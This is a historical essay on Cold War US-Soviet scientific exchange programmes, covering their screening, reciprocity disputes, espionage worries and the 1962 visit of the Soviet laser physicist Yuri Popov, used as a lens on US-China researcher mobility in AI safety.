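# Cold War Scientific Exchanges and US-China Researcher Mobility on AI Safety

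## The question and the exchange programmes behind it

From 1958 until the Soviet Union broke up in 1991, the United States and the Soviet Union hosted each other's scientists, students and scholars. The two countries were armed against each other with nuclear weapons throughout, and their governments negotiated how many people could visit, for how many months, and often in which subjects. Most who travelled to do research were exchange visitors, meaning researchers or students who worked temporarily in the other country under an agreed programme and then went home.

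The hope was that a visiting scientist would pick up a safety norm, a shared expectation about how people should test, limit or control a dangerous technology, and pass it on to colleagues and officials at home. The fear was capability leakage, in which the visitor would learn things that helped the rival build stronger weapons. Both can happen in one trip. A physicist who spends six months in a foreign laboratory may come back more supportive of arms control and better at physics.

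People now ask the same question about artificial intelligence. The United States and China build the most capable AI systems, their governments treat each other as rivals, and researchers from China make up a large part of the American AI workforce. AI safety research means making AI systems behave as intended, testing them for dangerous abilities, and preventing misuse or loss of control. A bad enough accident in one country could hurt the other, so each has a reason to want the other's engineers to be careful. But much of what engineers learn about making a system follow instructions also makes it more useful, including to an army. The Cold War programmes are an imperfect guide, because researcher mobility (all movement of researchers across borders) now includes many people who come to study and may stay for a job. Still, the programmes ran for decades between two hostile powers, and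 much of the American paperwork is now public.

### How a visit could spread a norm

The simplest way is persuasion. American officials put the most faith in it, though their aims were political and not about safety. The State Department's *Paper Prepared in the Department of State*, from June 1956, set the aim of showing Soviet intellectuals how much freedom of thought Americans had. According to the State Department's *Memorandum of Discussion at the 289th Meeting of the National Security Council* (1956), Secretary of State John Foster Dulles took the argument further later that month before the council, the president's forum for foreign and military policy. He expected Soviet citizens who knew how Americans lived to press for similar rights, which would leave their government less energy for fighting the West. Persuasion of this kind works only if other people come round to the visitor's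 view after the visitor gets home, and the government then gives way to them.

Shared methods require less, since nobody has to change their politics to adopt a better procedure. After a polio epidemic in Moscow in 1955, the Soviet Union got help with the Salk vaccine through an exchange of specialists. Byrnes (1976), a historian who took part in the exchanges, thought this gave Soviet leaders the most vivid proof that contact was worthwhile. In *Soviet-American Academic Exchanges, 1958-1975*, he reported that by the mid-1970s American and Soviet medical researchers had compiled a bilingual glossary, aligned their procedures and criteria, and begun to trade research materials. Medicine was an easy case, though, because both countries wanted fewer heart attacks and neither lost anything if the other had fewer too.

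Personal trust develops more slowly. In 1957 scientists from ten countries, including the United States and the Soviet Union, began the Pugwash Conferences, private meetings on nuclear weapons and disarmament. These were an early track two dialogue, in which experts talk without formally representing their governments. Byrnes wrote that members had come to like and trust each other and that many took their views to political leaders. He was careful about the effect, writing that Pugwash "may have exerted a considerable influence" at the top.

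In September 1954 the Soviet government let two specialists attend a cardiology congress in Washington and tour the country. One of them, Boris Petrovsky, became Soviet health minister in 1965. By Byrnes's account, he played an important part in expanding medical exchanges and signed a health agreement with the United States in May 1972. This is weak evidence of policy influence, meaning a change in a government's decision that can be traced at least partly to contact between scientists. The agreement came eighteen years after the trip, and by 1972 both governments wanted agreements of this kind for their own reasons.

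### What could leak

The hardest loss to measure is that of tacit knowledge, the know-how that people learn by working beside someone and that papers do not carry. The term comes from Michael Polanyi, a chemist who turned to philosophy. An experienced researcher knows how tightly to clamp a part, what a failing run looks like in its first minute, and which small adjustment rescues it. People can't write some of this down and don't bother to write down the rest. *Harvard Faculty Meets Soviets in Scientific* (1980), published in The Harvard Crimson, quotes an MIT chemist who remarked, when Soviet scientists came to Cambridge, Massachusetts, that year, that "talking always gets more details across" than reading a paper. This is one scientist's impression of ordinary conversation, but the details that make a visit worthwhile for a colleague are also the ones that would worry a security officer.

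A visitor can also learn to make better use of published work. Thousands of papers come out in any large field, and a visitor who spends a few months in a good department learns which ones the specialists believe. Although nobody has shared a secret, the visitor's home laboratory stops wasting time on dead ends.

Exchanges also carried a risk of espionage. A visitor who steals nothing may still bring back leads for spies, such as who works on what, which group has military money, and who is unhappy. At the 1956 meeting J. Edgar Hoover, the director of the FBI, listed cases from the previous six months in which Soviet visitors had spied. Admiral Arthur Radford, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, warned that Moscow would hand-pick every group it sent. The government responded with screening, which meant reviewing a proposed visitor, field and itinerary before or during a visit. According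 to the CIA's *Informal History* of the exchanges, one check was whether an itinerary would bring a Soviet-bloc visitor into contact with work under a Defense Department contract.

Finally, recruitment means that an intelligence service enlists a visitor before the trip, or enlists someone on the other side during it. The United States did this too. Before the formal programme began, several American scientists who received private invitations to the Soviet Union "happened to be" sources of the CIA's Contact Division, as the agency's historian put it. The division's chief saw such trips as a way to collect intelligence on its main target. Any count of what leaked out of American laboratories should also include what the United States learned in return.

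### The counterfactual test

A visit did harm only to the extent that the rival learned more, or learned it sooner, than it would have from papers, purchases or theft. Evidence that a visitor learned something is therefore not enough to measure the harm. If a Soviet institute could read a result in a journal, a visitor who heard about it in conversation took nothing extra home, unless he also learned the detail that made the method work. If the institute would otherwise have needed three years to find the method itself, the visit saved it up to three years.

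American hosts made a version of this argument to their own government. When officials refused visas to Soviet scientists, the hosts replied that the American work was already published while the Soviet work was largely unknown, so the United States would gain more than the Soviet Union. They had little success, according to the National Research Council's *Scientists, Engineers, and Track-Two Diplomacy* (2004), a history of the exchanges from the research arm of the American academies. The hosts were right about results, but their argument was weaker for tacit knowledge, which publications leave out.

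Officials could be careless with the test as well. Secretary of Commerce Sinclair Weeks told the 1956 meeting that since the law forbade the export of radio tubes to the Soviet Union, letting visiting Russians see them violated its spirit. But seeing a tube is different from receiving a shipment of them, and how much a visitor gains from seeing one depends on whether the visitor's country could already make the tubes or buy them elsewhere. Weeks did not address this.

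Claims of benefit have to pass the same test. If relations would have thawed anyway, the exchanges deserve no credit. Byrnes found that the number of visitors rose and fell about two years after relations improved or worsened, and concluded that exchanges had "reflected rather than directly affected" the major changes in relations. The totals behind that finding include athletes and ballet companies, so they cannot rule out that one well-placed physicist changed a minister's mind, but they do count against the idea that the number of visitors alone built trust.

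### The programmes

The exchanges began with a general agreement between the American and Soviet governments. President Dwight Eisenhower and the Soviet leaders had discussed wider contacts at the Geneva summit of July 1955. Talks opened in Washington in October 1957, the month the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, and ended on 27 January 1958. The Soviet side had by then suggested visits of three to six months, which a CIA committee noted was much longer than past practice. Only one of the agreement's fourteen sections dealt with higher education; the others covered areas such as broadcasting, films, athletes, doctors and farm specialists. The governments renewed the agreement every two years until 1973, when they signed for a longer term.

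It covered an exchange of graduate students and young scholars, with twenty going each way in 1958-59 and thirty in 1959-60, after a first Soviet offer of five, according to *Memorandum From Secretary of State Dulles to President Eisenhower*. The State Department gave the American side of the exchange to the Inter-University Committee on Travel Grants, which twelve scholars of Russia and Eastern Europe had founded in February 1956 to pay for thirty-day trips. The Committee's members wanted to get Americans into the Soviet Union, and accepted Soviet visitors only because Moscow would not otherwise allow long stays. In 1968 leading universities set up the International Research & Exchanges Board, or IREX, with help from the Ford Foundation, the State Department and two learned councils, according to IREX's *Our History*. IREX took over the Committee's programmes the next year. Byrnes calculated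 that between 1953 and 1974 the Ford Foundation gave the two bodies almost $7 million and the State Department gave them a little under $5 million.

The young scholars' exchange stayed small. Byrnes found that it did not pass its 1963-64 peak until 1975-76, when the Soviet side accepted 52 Americans. About one in ten of the American participants up to 1975 were scientists, since most had gone to study Russian history, politics or literature, while the great majority of the Soviet participants were scientists, so the two sides did not face the same risk. This imbalance contributed to years of quarrels over refusals and over reciprocity, the demand that each side give the other's visitors the same access its own visitors received.

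Senior scientists had a separate channel, the interacademy programme, which the US National Academy of Sciences and the Soviet Academy of Sciences agreed to on 9 July 1959. Under the terms Byrnes gives, over two years each side could send twenty prominent scientists to lecture and observe, half of them academy members. Another eighteen a year could make one-month surveys of specified fields, and specialists in six fields could spend a total of 32 months on research. The American academy is an honorary and advisory society with no laboratories, whereas the Soviet one ran the institutes that did nearly all of the country's basic research.

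According to the National Research Council, the interacademy programme had reached 167 person-months a year in each direction by the mid-1970s but had fallen to 50 by the early 1980s, after budget cuts at the National Science Foundation, which paid for it. Byrnes, however, wrote that the size of the exchange hardly changed after 1964, and the quotas he gives for 1962 work out at about 90 person-months a year. The Council's figures are probably better, because it belongs to the institution that ran the programme and was looking back over the whole period. On either count the programme was tiny, since 167 person-months a year is about fourteen people at any one time and 50 is about four.

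The largest expansion came with détente, the easing of tension in the early 1970s. Henry Kissinger, President Richard Nixon's national security adviser and later secretary of state, promoted 11 intergovernmental agreements in science and technology. The CIA's historian listed eight, on the environment, medicine, space, science and technology, agriculture, the oceans, transport and atomic energy. The CIA's *Soviet-U.S. Bilateral Agreements* adds energy, artificial heart research and housing. An American agency was in charge of each agreement, which could include delegations, joint symposia, long research stays and exchanges of technology. The agreements produced working groups and sub-groups faster than the intelligence agencies could follow. The historian complained that Washington had argued for more than two years before signing the 1958 agreement, but was now arguing after it had signed.

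These agreements were fragile because they served a political purpose. In *Memorandum From the President's Assistant for National Security Affairs*, Kissinger told Nixon that scientific cooperation could help improve overall relations. According to the Reagan Library's *U.S.-Soviet Relations*, Washington let the space, energy and science agreements lapse in 1982 when relations soured, but the agreements on health, the environment and the artificial heart stayed active, as did the academies' exchange.

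### What each side wanted

Dulles told the National Security Council in 1956 that Moscow's two aims were to gain useful technical information and to set a precedent that would open the doors of weaker countries. The Soviet opening offer in 1957, for 56 short delegations in fields such as metallurgy, mining, electronics, machine tools and plastics, fits the first aim. The Soviet Academy likewise picked the fields in which the country was weakest and assigned scholars to go abroad and strengthen them.

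The American government wanted Soviet society to change. *Statement by the President on the Agreement With the Soviet Union* (Eisenhower, 1958) publicly expressed hope for "a better understanding" between the two peoples. That same month Eisenhower privately suggested a larger student exchange to Dulles, "in the interest of accelerating the awakening of Russia". The government often held back approval of technical visits, which the Soviets wanted, to get cultural and informational ones in return. Treasury Secretary George Humphrey told the 1956 meeting that members should either accept the danger of this policy or reject the policy, and they accepted the danger. The CIA's committee on exchanges then had to get as much intelligence as possible from the visits while limiting American losses of technology and intelligence.

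American scientists had aims of their own, and in 1977 a National Academy of Sciences panel under Carl Kaysen of Princeton wrote them out. The National Research Council reprints the list, which in shortened form runs:

- **World science:** train young scientists, communicate existing knowledge, produce new knowledge together, and plan research so that each country does what it does best.
- **American science:** all of the above, with special attention to knowledge, materials and techniques not available elsewhere, and to fields in which the Soviet Union was ahead.
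- **Watching Soviet science:** keep track of its abilities and of where the money went.
- **The international scientific community:** make personal contacts, encourage colleagues working under repression, draw the Soviet Union fully into international science, and gain new cultural perspectives.
- **Global problems:** health, food, disarmament, energy and the environment.
- **Politics:** keep communication open between scientists as leadership groups, contribute to détente, and help keep science humane and liberal.
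- **Economics:** promote trade in technology and other trade connected with research.

Disarmament is mentioned in a single word, and the safe handling of dangerous technology is not a separate aim. Any spread of safety norms through these programmes would therefore be mostly a side effect.

The Kaysen panel surveyed more than 100 American participants and judged the interacademy programme worthwhile. It valued the wider scientific community and the view into Soviet science above the direct research results. It conceded that Americans had probably taught their Soviet colleagues more than they had learned, but expected the balance to even out. It was not very worried about the transfer of sensitive technology, because the programme dealt with basic research. The Academy was reviewing its own programme with the help of people who had chosen to take part, and such people tend to think well of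 the experience. The admission that Americans probably taught more than they learned runs against that bias, which makes it the most believable finding in the report.

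## The young scholars' exchange and the fight over reciprocity, 1958-1975

Unlike the interacademy programme, in which scientists visited other scientists, the young scholars' exchange mostly traded Soviet scientists for American specialists on Russia. About four in five Soviet nominees worked in science or technology, compared with one in ten of the Americans, and in 1969-70 all twenty-nine Soviet participants did. Up to 1969, the average Soviet participant was thirty-four and the average American twenty-six, so American laboratories were getting experienced researchers while many of the Americans in Moscow were still graduate students. Today's flow of AI researchers from China to the United States is roughly parallel to this imbalance.

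These figures come from Byrnes's *Soviet-American Academic Exchanges, 1958-1975*, which he based mainly on his own work with the Inter-University Committee from 1956 to 1969. His counts are probably sound, since some of them weaken the American case. His judgements need more care, because he had been one of the negotiators and thought IREX was softer than the Committee had been.

The mismatch was partly an American choice. In the 1950s most American scientists thought they had little to learn in the Soviet Union, and few of them knew Russian. Congressmen still complained, among them Michael Feighan of Ohio, who said that the United States was training Russian scientists in exchange for places for American students. The State Department, which depended on Congress for money, pressed for a quota under which half the Americans would be scientists and no more than half the Soviet visitors would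 be. The Committee refused because it objected to quotas on principle, could not find enough qualified American scientists who wanted to go, and expected the Soviet government to use the rule as an excuse for new restrictions.

The American public was also unclear about what the programme was. In a Harris poll from December 1963, which Byrnes reports, 69 per cent of Americans approved of exchanging young scholars but 54 per cent opposed exchanging scientists and engineers, even though most of the young scholars the Soviets sent were scientists and engineers.

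### Who refused whom

The 1958 agreement left each country to choose its own participants, and the State Department apparently assumed that anyone nominated would get in. Byrnes gives the numbers from which these rates follow:

| Reason the nominee did not go | Years | Nominees lost | Total nominated | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet government refused an American | 1958-69 | 55 | 390 | 14% |
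| State Department refused a Soviet scholar | 1958-69 | 47 | 457 | 10% |
| American universities could not place a Soviet scholar | 1958-69 | 39 | 457 | 9% |
| State Department refused a Soviet scholar | 1969-75 | 17 | about 250 | 7% |

Moscow refused nominees slightly more often than Washington did, but American universities also failed to place some Soviet nominees. If no one was counted both as refused by Washington and as unplaced by the universities, nearly one in five Soviet nominees failed to get a place before 1970, compared with one in seven Americans. The universities' reasons were mostly practical. For example, no professor could supervise a project on building railway engines. After 1969 Moscow turned down about four Americans a year until 1974-75, when it accepted every nominee for the first time since 1962.

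A third of the State Department's early refusals were for 1964-65 alone. It rejected sixteen of that year's forty-six Soviet nominees: six in nuclear research, five in advanced computing and automatic control, and five in electronics. Without that year, its refusal rate falls to under 8 per cent. Byrnes and some colleagues suspected that the Soviet Ministry of Higher Education had nominated these men expecting refusals but hoping that one or two would be accepted. The ministry may also have wanted an excuse for turning down twelve Americans that year.

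The Soviet ministry refused some American applicants for political reasons. It turned away Americans who wanted to study modern politics, the Soviet economy, religious sects, relations between Russians and national minorities, or Russian foreign policy, even that of the nineteenth century. It told one applicant who had proposed to study land rent on collective farms to read Premier Khrushchev's speeches instead. Between 1958 and 1969 it refused five of the twelve Americans who wanted to work on the Soviet economy, while the Committee found places for all twenty-six Soviet economists with similar interests.

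The United States refused people mostly for military reasons. The State Department consulted the Defense Department, and intelligence agencies also reviewed visitors. The State Department refused people in fields such as high-speed gas dynamics, high-energy physics and microelectronics, many of which would have required a security clearance even for an American. It also refused people when Moscow seemed to be using the exchange to get around another promise. In 1962, for instance, it turned away a computer specialist because the Soviet Union had not carried out an agreed exchange of computing delegations. The Committee sometimes talked the State Department out of a refusal when the Defense Department's explanation was weak. Byrnes says that the Soviet government never protested the security refusals, presumably because it understood them.

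Americans learned which subjects were hopeless and stopped proposing them. None applied to study the purges or the lives of Soviet leaders, and in 1971-72 none of IREX's thirty-five participants was a political scientist. But the Soviet ministry kept nominating people in sensitive fields. The 14 per cent therefore understates how much Moscow closed off, while the American figure includes repeated nominations that the ministry could have expected to fail.

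### Unequal access after arrival

The American negotiators had made their agreement with the wrong part of the Soviet government. The Ministry of Higher Education ran the universities, which mainly taught, and had little influence over the Academy of Sciences and its research institutes. The ministry could nominate Academy scientists for places at American universities, but it could rarely get Americans into Academy institutes. The State Department had told American universities little during the talks of 1957-58, and none of the Americans who founded the programme had suggested including the Academy.

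The Committee spent years trying to repair this. In November 1959 it secured an appendix to the exchange agreement that allowed work in research institutes "where appropriate and possible", but the appendix made no difference. In March 1961 a Soviet deputy minister visiting Indiana agreed that his ministry "will take measures necessary" to open more institutions. In the translation he sent after returning home, the ministry promised only to "consider" such measures. In 1975-76 the ministry placed only one of its fifty-two Americans in an Academy institute.

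The geographic contrast is even more striking, though it mattered less. Between 1958 and 1969 the Committee placed Soviet visitors in sixty-two institutions in thirty-four cities, while the ministry sent all but eleven of the Americans to Moscow or Leningrad. Most Americans wanted to be in those two cities, which had the best libraries and archives. All fifty nominees in 1961-62 asked for one or the other.

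Access to archives was a more serious grievance, because historians had come to the Soviet Union to use them. In 1958-59 one of the six Americans who asked for archival material got it, late in the year. Six of ten got it in 1960-61, and nobody did in 1961-62. Travel was also tightly controlled. One American spent more than forty hours getting permission for a research trip from Moscow to Leningrad that the ministry had already approved when it accepted him. Soviet visitors, meanwhile, bought second-hand cars and toured the United States. In July 1962 the State Department opened closed areas of the United States to exchange visitors and offered to drop all travel limits if Moscow did the same, but Moscow had still not answered by 1975.

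Police pressure made things worse. The Soviet government expelled seven of the 320 Americans in the programme between 1958 and 1969. Another eighteen left early because the KGB, the Soviet security service, had frightened them or because the American embassy told them to go. These twenty-five people were about one in thirteen of the Americans in the programme.

Scholars who lived in the rival country could evidently come to trust their colleagues there more and its government less. According to Byrnes, the American specialists on Russia generally came home more critical of the Soviet system than when they left, although many admired the scholars they had worked with. In *Cultural Ambassadors*, Hester (2016) studied the reports that participants wrote for the exchange organisers on their return, and argued that these Americans used an image of an inferior Soviet Union to confirm their belief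 in American superiority. According to Zhuk (2013), many Soviet specialists on the United States, looking back in the 1990s, valued the new international community of scholars that the exchanges had created.

### When a matching refusal worked

The American universities refused to copy Soviet restrictions by closing recent American history to Soviet scholars, or to punish those already on campus for their government's actions. They could still withhold places, so the Committee told the ministry that it would take about as many Soviet scholars as the ministry took Americans. In some disputes, the Committee answered a Soviet refusal with one of its own.

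In June 1961 the ministry nominated two Soviet nuclear physicists after refusing an American one. The Committee offered to take both if the ministry would accept an American the following year. The State Department and the Atomic Energy Commission, which oversaw American nuclear research, approved the offer. The ministry did not reply, so the Committee refused the two men, and the next year the ministry placed every American nominee. The refusal may have helped, but relations were improving in 1962 and a new agreement that March enlarged the exchanges by almost 15 per cent, so the ministry might have placed them anyway. The State Department made a similar offer on high-energy physics in August 1961. Moscow ignored it, and the department continued to refuse Soviet nominees in that field.

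In June 1963 the ministry turned down three Americans for reasons the Committee thought indefensible, and the Committee held back three Soviet nominees in similar fields. Neither side gave way, and six scholars missed a year abroad through no fault of their own.

The Committee proposed a swap in 1965, with each side accepting one of the other's mathematical economists, and the ministry agreed. The offer worked better than the penalty the Committee had tried earlier, but the ministry rejected a similar trade in 1969.

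In August 1966 the Soviet Foreign Ministry denied a visa to an American whom the education ministry had already accepted. In response, the Committee turned away a Soviet scholar whose research would have been expensive to support. It refused him again when the education ministry tried to send him in place of another nominee it had withdrawn. Byrnes records no concession in return, which is not surprising, because the Committee was pressuring officials who had not made the decision and probably could not reverse it.

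IREX had two clearer wins in 1975. In January the ministry announced that American married couples would have to pay an extra thirty roubles a month for their rooms. IREX said it would cut its spending on Soviet visitors by the same amount, and the ministry backed down. That spring the Soviet government denied a visa to an American scholar whom the Soviet Academy had accepted. IREX held up a Soviet scholar's visa request, then let him in when his institute pleaded for him. It then refused to receive another Soviet scholar, who had behaved badly on an earlier visit. When the Academy rejected two more Americans, IREX suspended the whole programme for senior scholars, and the Academy then accepted both.

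Retaliation worked best when the demand was small and the officials on the other side could grant it themselves. A dispute over rent met both conditions. Suspending a whole programme also threatened the Soviet side with a greater loss than that of one or two nominees. But by 1975 the Soviet government badly wanted Western science and grain, so IREX had a much stronger bargaining position than the Committee had in 1963.

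The American side also had trouble carrying out its threats. In 1971-72 IREX rejected a Soviet nominee to protest Soviet refusals, then admitted him because American scholars asked it to. Any American professor who wanted a particular visitor had a reason to undermine the policy, whereas the Soviet government could override its own scholars.

### Barghoorn and Toronto

On the night of 31 October 1963, outside the Metropol Hotel in Moscow, someone pushed what looked like a roll of newspapers into the hands of Frederick Barghoorn, a Yale professor of Soviet affairs. The police then seized him. Barghoorn gave this account at a press conference, according to the NZPA-Reuter report *Barghoorn Tells Of Arrest*. The Soviet authorities held him as a spy for 16 days and did not tell the American government for much of that time. According to the American Presidency Project's transcript, President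 John F. Kennedy said publicly that Barghoorn "was not on an intelligence mission of any kind" and had helped to arrange scientific exchanges.

Nobody outside the Soviet government knew why it had arrested Barghoorn. Two days earlier, the FBI had caught a KGB agent named Ivanov in New York, according to the Mary Ferrell Foundation's *A Record from Mary's Database*. Allen Dulles, the former head of the CIA, thought Moscow wanted someone to trade. *Russia*, a Time article from that month, also gave the theory that the Kremlin meant to scare Soviet citizens away from foreigners. Barghoorn thought minor officials might have made a mistake. The timing supports Dulles's theory, but Kennedy had already ruled out a swap, and Moscow let Barghoorn go, citing the president's "personal concern".

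The Committee had been ready to recall its scholars and close its members' campuses to Soviet visitors. An American delegation was about to leave for Moscow to negotiate cultural exchanges, according to The Press' *ESPIONAGE CHARGE* (1963), a newspaper report. The Soviet government therefore risked losing the programme as well as some goodwill. The release came before anyone had to act, so it is impossible to separate the effect of the Committee's plans from that of Kennedy's protest.

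The University of Toronto had run a small exchange with the Soviet ministry since 1963. In January 1971 the ministry cancelled the exchange and recalled its participants because the university continued to employ, in a non-academic post, a Soviet physicist who had defected in 1966. That October the Canadian and Soviet governments signed a cultural agreement, and a national programme replaced most of the arrangements between individual universities.

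Toronto's exchange visitors had no part in the quarrel, and the Committee's scholars had no part in Barghoorn's arrest. A host that wants an exchange to last has to expect trouble that starts outside the exchange, including when a visitor or emigrant decides not to go home.

### Did the exchanges follow politics?

Byrnes's claim that the number of visitors trailed political changes by about two years is one of the few general findings in his book that anyone can check. His own record of agreements and totals gives these cases:

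| Change in relations | Change in the exchanges | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Soviet forces shoot down an American U-2 spy plane, May 1960 | Moscow expels two Americans in June and delays autumn placements | Weeks |
| Relations improve in 1962, leading to a nuclear test ban treaty in summer 1963 | Young scholars peak in 1963-64; American visitors under all programmes peak in 1964 and 1965 | None to two years |
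| Khrushchev falls in October 1964 and the war in Vietnam grows | Academic exchanges reach their lowest point in 1967 | Two to three years |
| Détente begins in 1969; a larger exchange agreement follows in February 1970 | American totals rise substantially only in 1973; young scholars regain their old peak in 1974-75 | Three to five years |

Two years is a fair middle value for the delay, but the range is wide, and the U-2 crisis hurt the exchanges much faster than détente helped them recover. Some of the delay was administrative, since the agreements ran for two years, universities had to nominate people months ahead, and Soviet answers often came late.

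The February 1964 agreement does not fit this pattern, because it cut the academic programmes substantially in a good political year, only months after the test ban treaty. Byrnes's better explanation is that the Committee itself cut the main programme from fifty places to forty, because Moscow had refused too many Americans and confined the rest to two cities. If so, the exchange shrank because of its own disputes. Byrnes also puts the cuts down partly to the changed atmosphere after Khrushchev's removal, but Khrushchev did not fall until eight months after the agreement.

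Four turning points in seventeen years are too few to establish a fixed delay. They support the weaker claim that politics usually moved first, since the number of visitors never rose before relations improved at any of the four. The exchange could still have slowly affected politics. By July 1964, seven Soviet alumni of the exchange were working in the United States as diplomats, at the United Nations or for the Soviet media, and the visitor totals would not reflect whatever they told Moscow about the country.

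### Strict reciprocity or "reasonable equity"

The general exchange agreement expired in 1980 after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, and President Ronald Reagan and the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev signed a new one at Geneva in November 1985. Two months later the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank in Washington, argued in a publication for much tougher terms. Heritage lists James Phillips as the author, although Mikhail Tsypkin, a specialist in Soviet studies, signed the text.

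Phillips (1986), in *U.S.-Soviet Academic Exchanges No Longer Should Favor Moscow*, proposed admitting Soviet scientists only in proportion to the number of Americans who could study contemporary Soviet politics without obstruction, and only with reasonable assurance that no militarily significant technology would leak. In 1961 the Committee had tried to match physicist for physicist. Under Phillips's proposal, Moscow would instead have to give Americans access to its closely guarded political life to get the laboratory time it wanted.

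Byrnes described the Committee's aim as "reasonable equity, not mathematical equality". In practice, the Committee took roughly equal numbers and pressed hard over unfair refusals, but it did not impose Soviet-style limits on Soviet visitors. He thought such limits would violate American values and in the long run hurt the United States more than the Soviet Union.

Byrnes and Heritage were closer than they sound. In his conclusion, Byrnes also wanted to give Moscow access to advanced technology only as it allowed freer movement. He differed from Heritage mainly over method. He disliked the bookkeeping that a strict ratio requires and complained that the exchange had already become barter, with a laboratory weighed against a library.

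The evidence for the tougher rule is thin. Phillips suggested that stricter visa decisions in the early 1980s had perhaps forced Moscow to accept more Americans working on contemporary Soviet affairs. But Moscow had begun doing so a decade earlier, during détente, when it accepted eight political scientists, three sociologists and two economists for 1974-75. Phillips also wrote that national security was "rarely, if ever" a factor in visa decisions in the 1970s. That is wrong for the young scholars' exchange, because the State Department refused seventeen Soviet nominees between 1969 and 1975, all of them in fields close to national security. The complaint may be fairer for the big intergovernmental agreements, which by the late 1970s brought in nearly 1,000 Soviet visitors a year, often with too little notice for a proper review.

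Strict reciprocity also does little to prevent capability leakage. If a Soviet engineer learns something in Michigan that improves a weapon, an American's year in a Moscow archive does not undo it. Screening has to catch that case, whatever the ratio of visitors. If screening finds no danger, turning the engineer away is useful only as pressure, and pressure had mostly won small concessions, such as a rent reversal or a few admissions. In 1962 someone proposed using it to win the largest concession, access to Academy institutes, by closing American universities to scholars from institutes that shut Americans out. The universities would not agree, so the proposal was never tried.

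## A Soviet laser physicist's visit in 1962 and the CIA's argument about it

In the winter of 1961-62 Yuri Popov, a physicist at the Lebedev Institute in Moscow, came to the United States under the interacademy programme and toured its laser laboratories. The laser was less than two years old, and American magazines were already writing about laser beams that could destroy missiles. Amos Wylie, in *Unfair Exchange*, used the visit to argue against receiving Soviet scientists in any field related to weapons. James McGrath replied to him in *The Scientific and Cultural Exchange*. Guy Coriden had described Soviet tactics a few years earlier in *The Intelligence Hand in East-West Exchange Visits*. All three wrote from inside American intelligence, in a classified CIA journal, so they asked mainly what each side had learned from the other and did not discuss whether visits made anyone more careful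 with weapons.

### What Popov saw and what he took home

Popov was to do research at Harvard, visit MIT, Columbia and two universities in California, and attend a physics meeting in New York. Wylie quoted two unnamed Americans who had met him. One, a professor of electrical engineering, had Popov in his laboratory for a week in February 1962. Popov told him that the Lebedev Institute had a "ruby maser", an early name for a ruby laser, and that he was fascinated by an American one that could burn through six razor blades. The professor concluded that Popov had come to learn as much as possible about American lasers. The professor also expected a laser to be able to destroy a missile in flight within five years, but did not tell Popov this.

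The other was a physicist who had dinner with Popov and thoroughly disliked him. Popov wanted to buy an American laser and American ruby crystals, which he thought were better than Soviet ones. He boasted that Soviet visitors could "buy all the technical information we need", meaning publications on open sale. The physicist admitted that Popov sometimes knew the subject better than he did.

Wylie concluded that Popov had largely succeeded in his mission and was now helping Moscow win the race for a laser weapon. But in the passages Wylie quoted, neither American named a technique or result that Popov had learned.

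Later Russian accounts suggest the loss was small. A group at the Lebedev Institute got its own ruby laser working on 18 September 1961, a month after an American journal published a description of the first one and five months before Popov's week with the professor. Two of the builders describe this work in Масалов, Леонтович and colleagues (2010), *Отделение оптики ФИАН*, a history from the institute. They recall improving their crystals until their laser could burn through razor blades too. At about the same time, they received an American ruby "through the espionage line", and it worked about as well as their own. An American ruby bought by Popov would therefore have taught them little. The builders were writing almost fifty years later and were proud of their work, but the institute's December 1961 report also describes the laser.

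Popov was a theorist who worked on semiconductor lasers. According to *Страсти по лазеру* (Носов and Сметанов, 2012), a Russian history of these lasers, he lectured on his group's ideas at Harvard in December 1961 and then at Columbia, after which two IBM physicists took him to a restaurant to ask for more. One of them, Marshall Nathan, helped make one of the first semiconductor lasers in autumn 1962. But in *Invention of the Injection Laser at IBM* (1987), Nathan credited his department director's persistence and American reports in 1962 that gallium arsenide emitted light unusually efficiently. There is no better evidence that IBM gained from its contact with Popov than that Moscow did.

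After Popov returned, the Lebedev Institute was still concentrating on indium antimonide. It then received an advance copy of an American paper on a laser made from a different material, gallium arsenide. The paper gave the institute the decisive clue, and it built a gallium arsenide laser within a couple of weeks in December 1962. Popov's months in America may have helped his colleagues act on the paper quickly, but neither Russian account gives evidence of that.

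### Wylie's four premises

Besides citing Popov, Wylie argued that exchanges in fields such as lasers, computers, acoustics and nuclear physics would give the Soviet Union a net intelligence gain, because of how Moscow sent people and what they could do with a visit.

Wylie began by claiming that the Soviet state chose, briefed and debriefed every visitor. He argued that Moscow let scientists out only if the trip served its aims, so Americans had to assume that each one was an agent. He cited the chemist Oleg Pirogov, who left the United States suddenly in October 1961, supposedly because of a family emergency. Others said that Moscow had recalled him for openly despising its officials in New York. American travellers, by contrast, were volunteers who mostly knew no Russian, and some would not talk to the CIA when they got back. The contrast was real, but Wylie treated both loyal and disloyal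 visitors as proof of Soviet control, so it is hard to see what kind of visitor he would have accepted as evidence against his claim.

His next premise was that the visitors came to learn about fields in which America led. Oleg Roman, for instance, came on the student exchange although he supervised 30 or 40 people in a powder metallurgy laboratory in Minsk. He did research at the Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute and went to three meetings of American specialists in his field. In this he was typical of the exchange's Soviet participants.

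The hosts argued that American work was already published. Wylie answered that a visit made the papers more useful, and that a good specialist would also probe the border between open and secret work. This was his strongest point, and other intelligence officials had evidence for it. Coriden reported that Soviet visitors had taken home some Western methods that they should already have known from their thorough reading but had apparently needed to see for themselves. The Intelligence Advisory Committee's *Third Semi-Annual Report of IAC Ad Hoc Committee on Exchanges* (1958) describes a 1957 Soviet delegation that knew the American literature on processing taconite, a low-grade iron ore, but still seemed to gain from watching the process.

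Finally, Wylie argued that visits would not spread a truer picture of America, because the Communist Party would keep home anyone the trip might change. If Americans wanted to influence Soviet opinion, they could invite poets and athletes, who would not take military science home. But the Party could keep home only people whose change of mind it could foresee. The government's own exchanges committee was more hopeful, and had advised in June 1959 that long student exchanges should generally benefit the United States by exposing Soviet youth to American life, according to the State Department's *Memorandum to the President's Special Assistant* (1959). This was a prediction made after less than a year of the programme, and many of the "youth" were in their thirties.

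Wylie then demanded that supporters prove, with specific and reliable evidence, that most exchanges in these fields had brought the United States a net gain. He had never seen such proof. But he gave no count of his own, and he named too few visitors to show what had happened in most cases.

### McGrath's bargain

McGrath granted that much of this was true. He reported that the exchanges committee, in its latest annual review, thought the Soviet Union could have made a "slight net gain" from scientific exchanges. The exception was atomic energy, where carefully negotiated visits had left the United States ahead.

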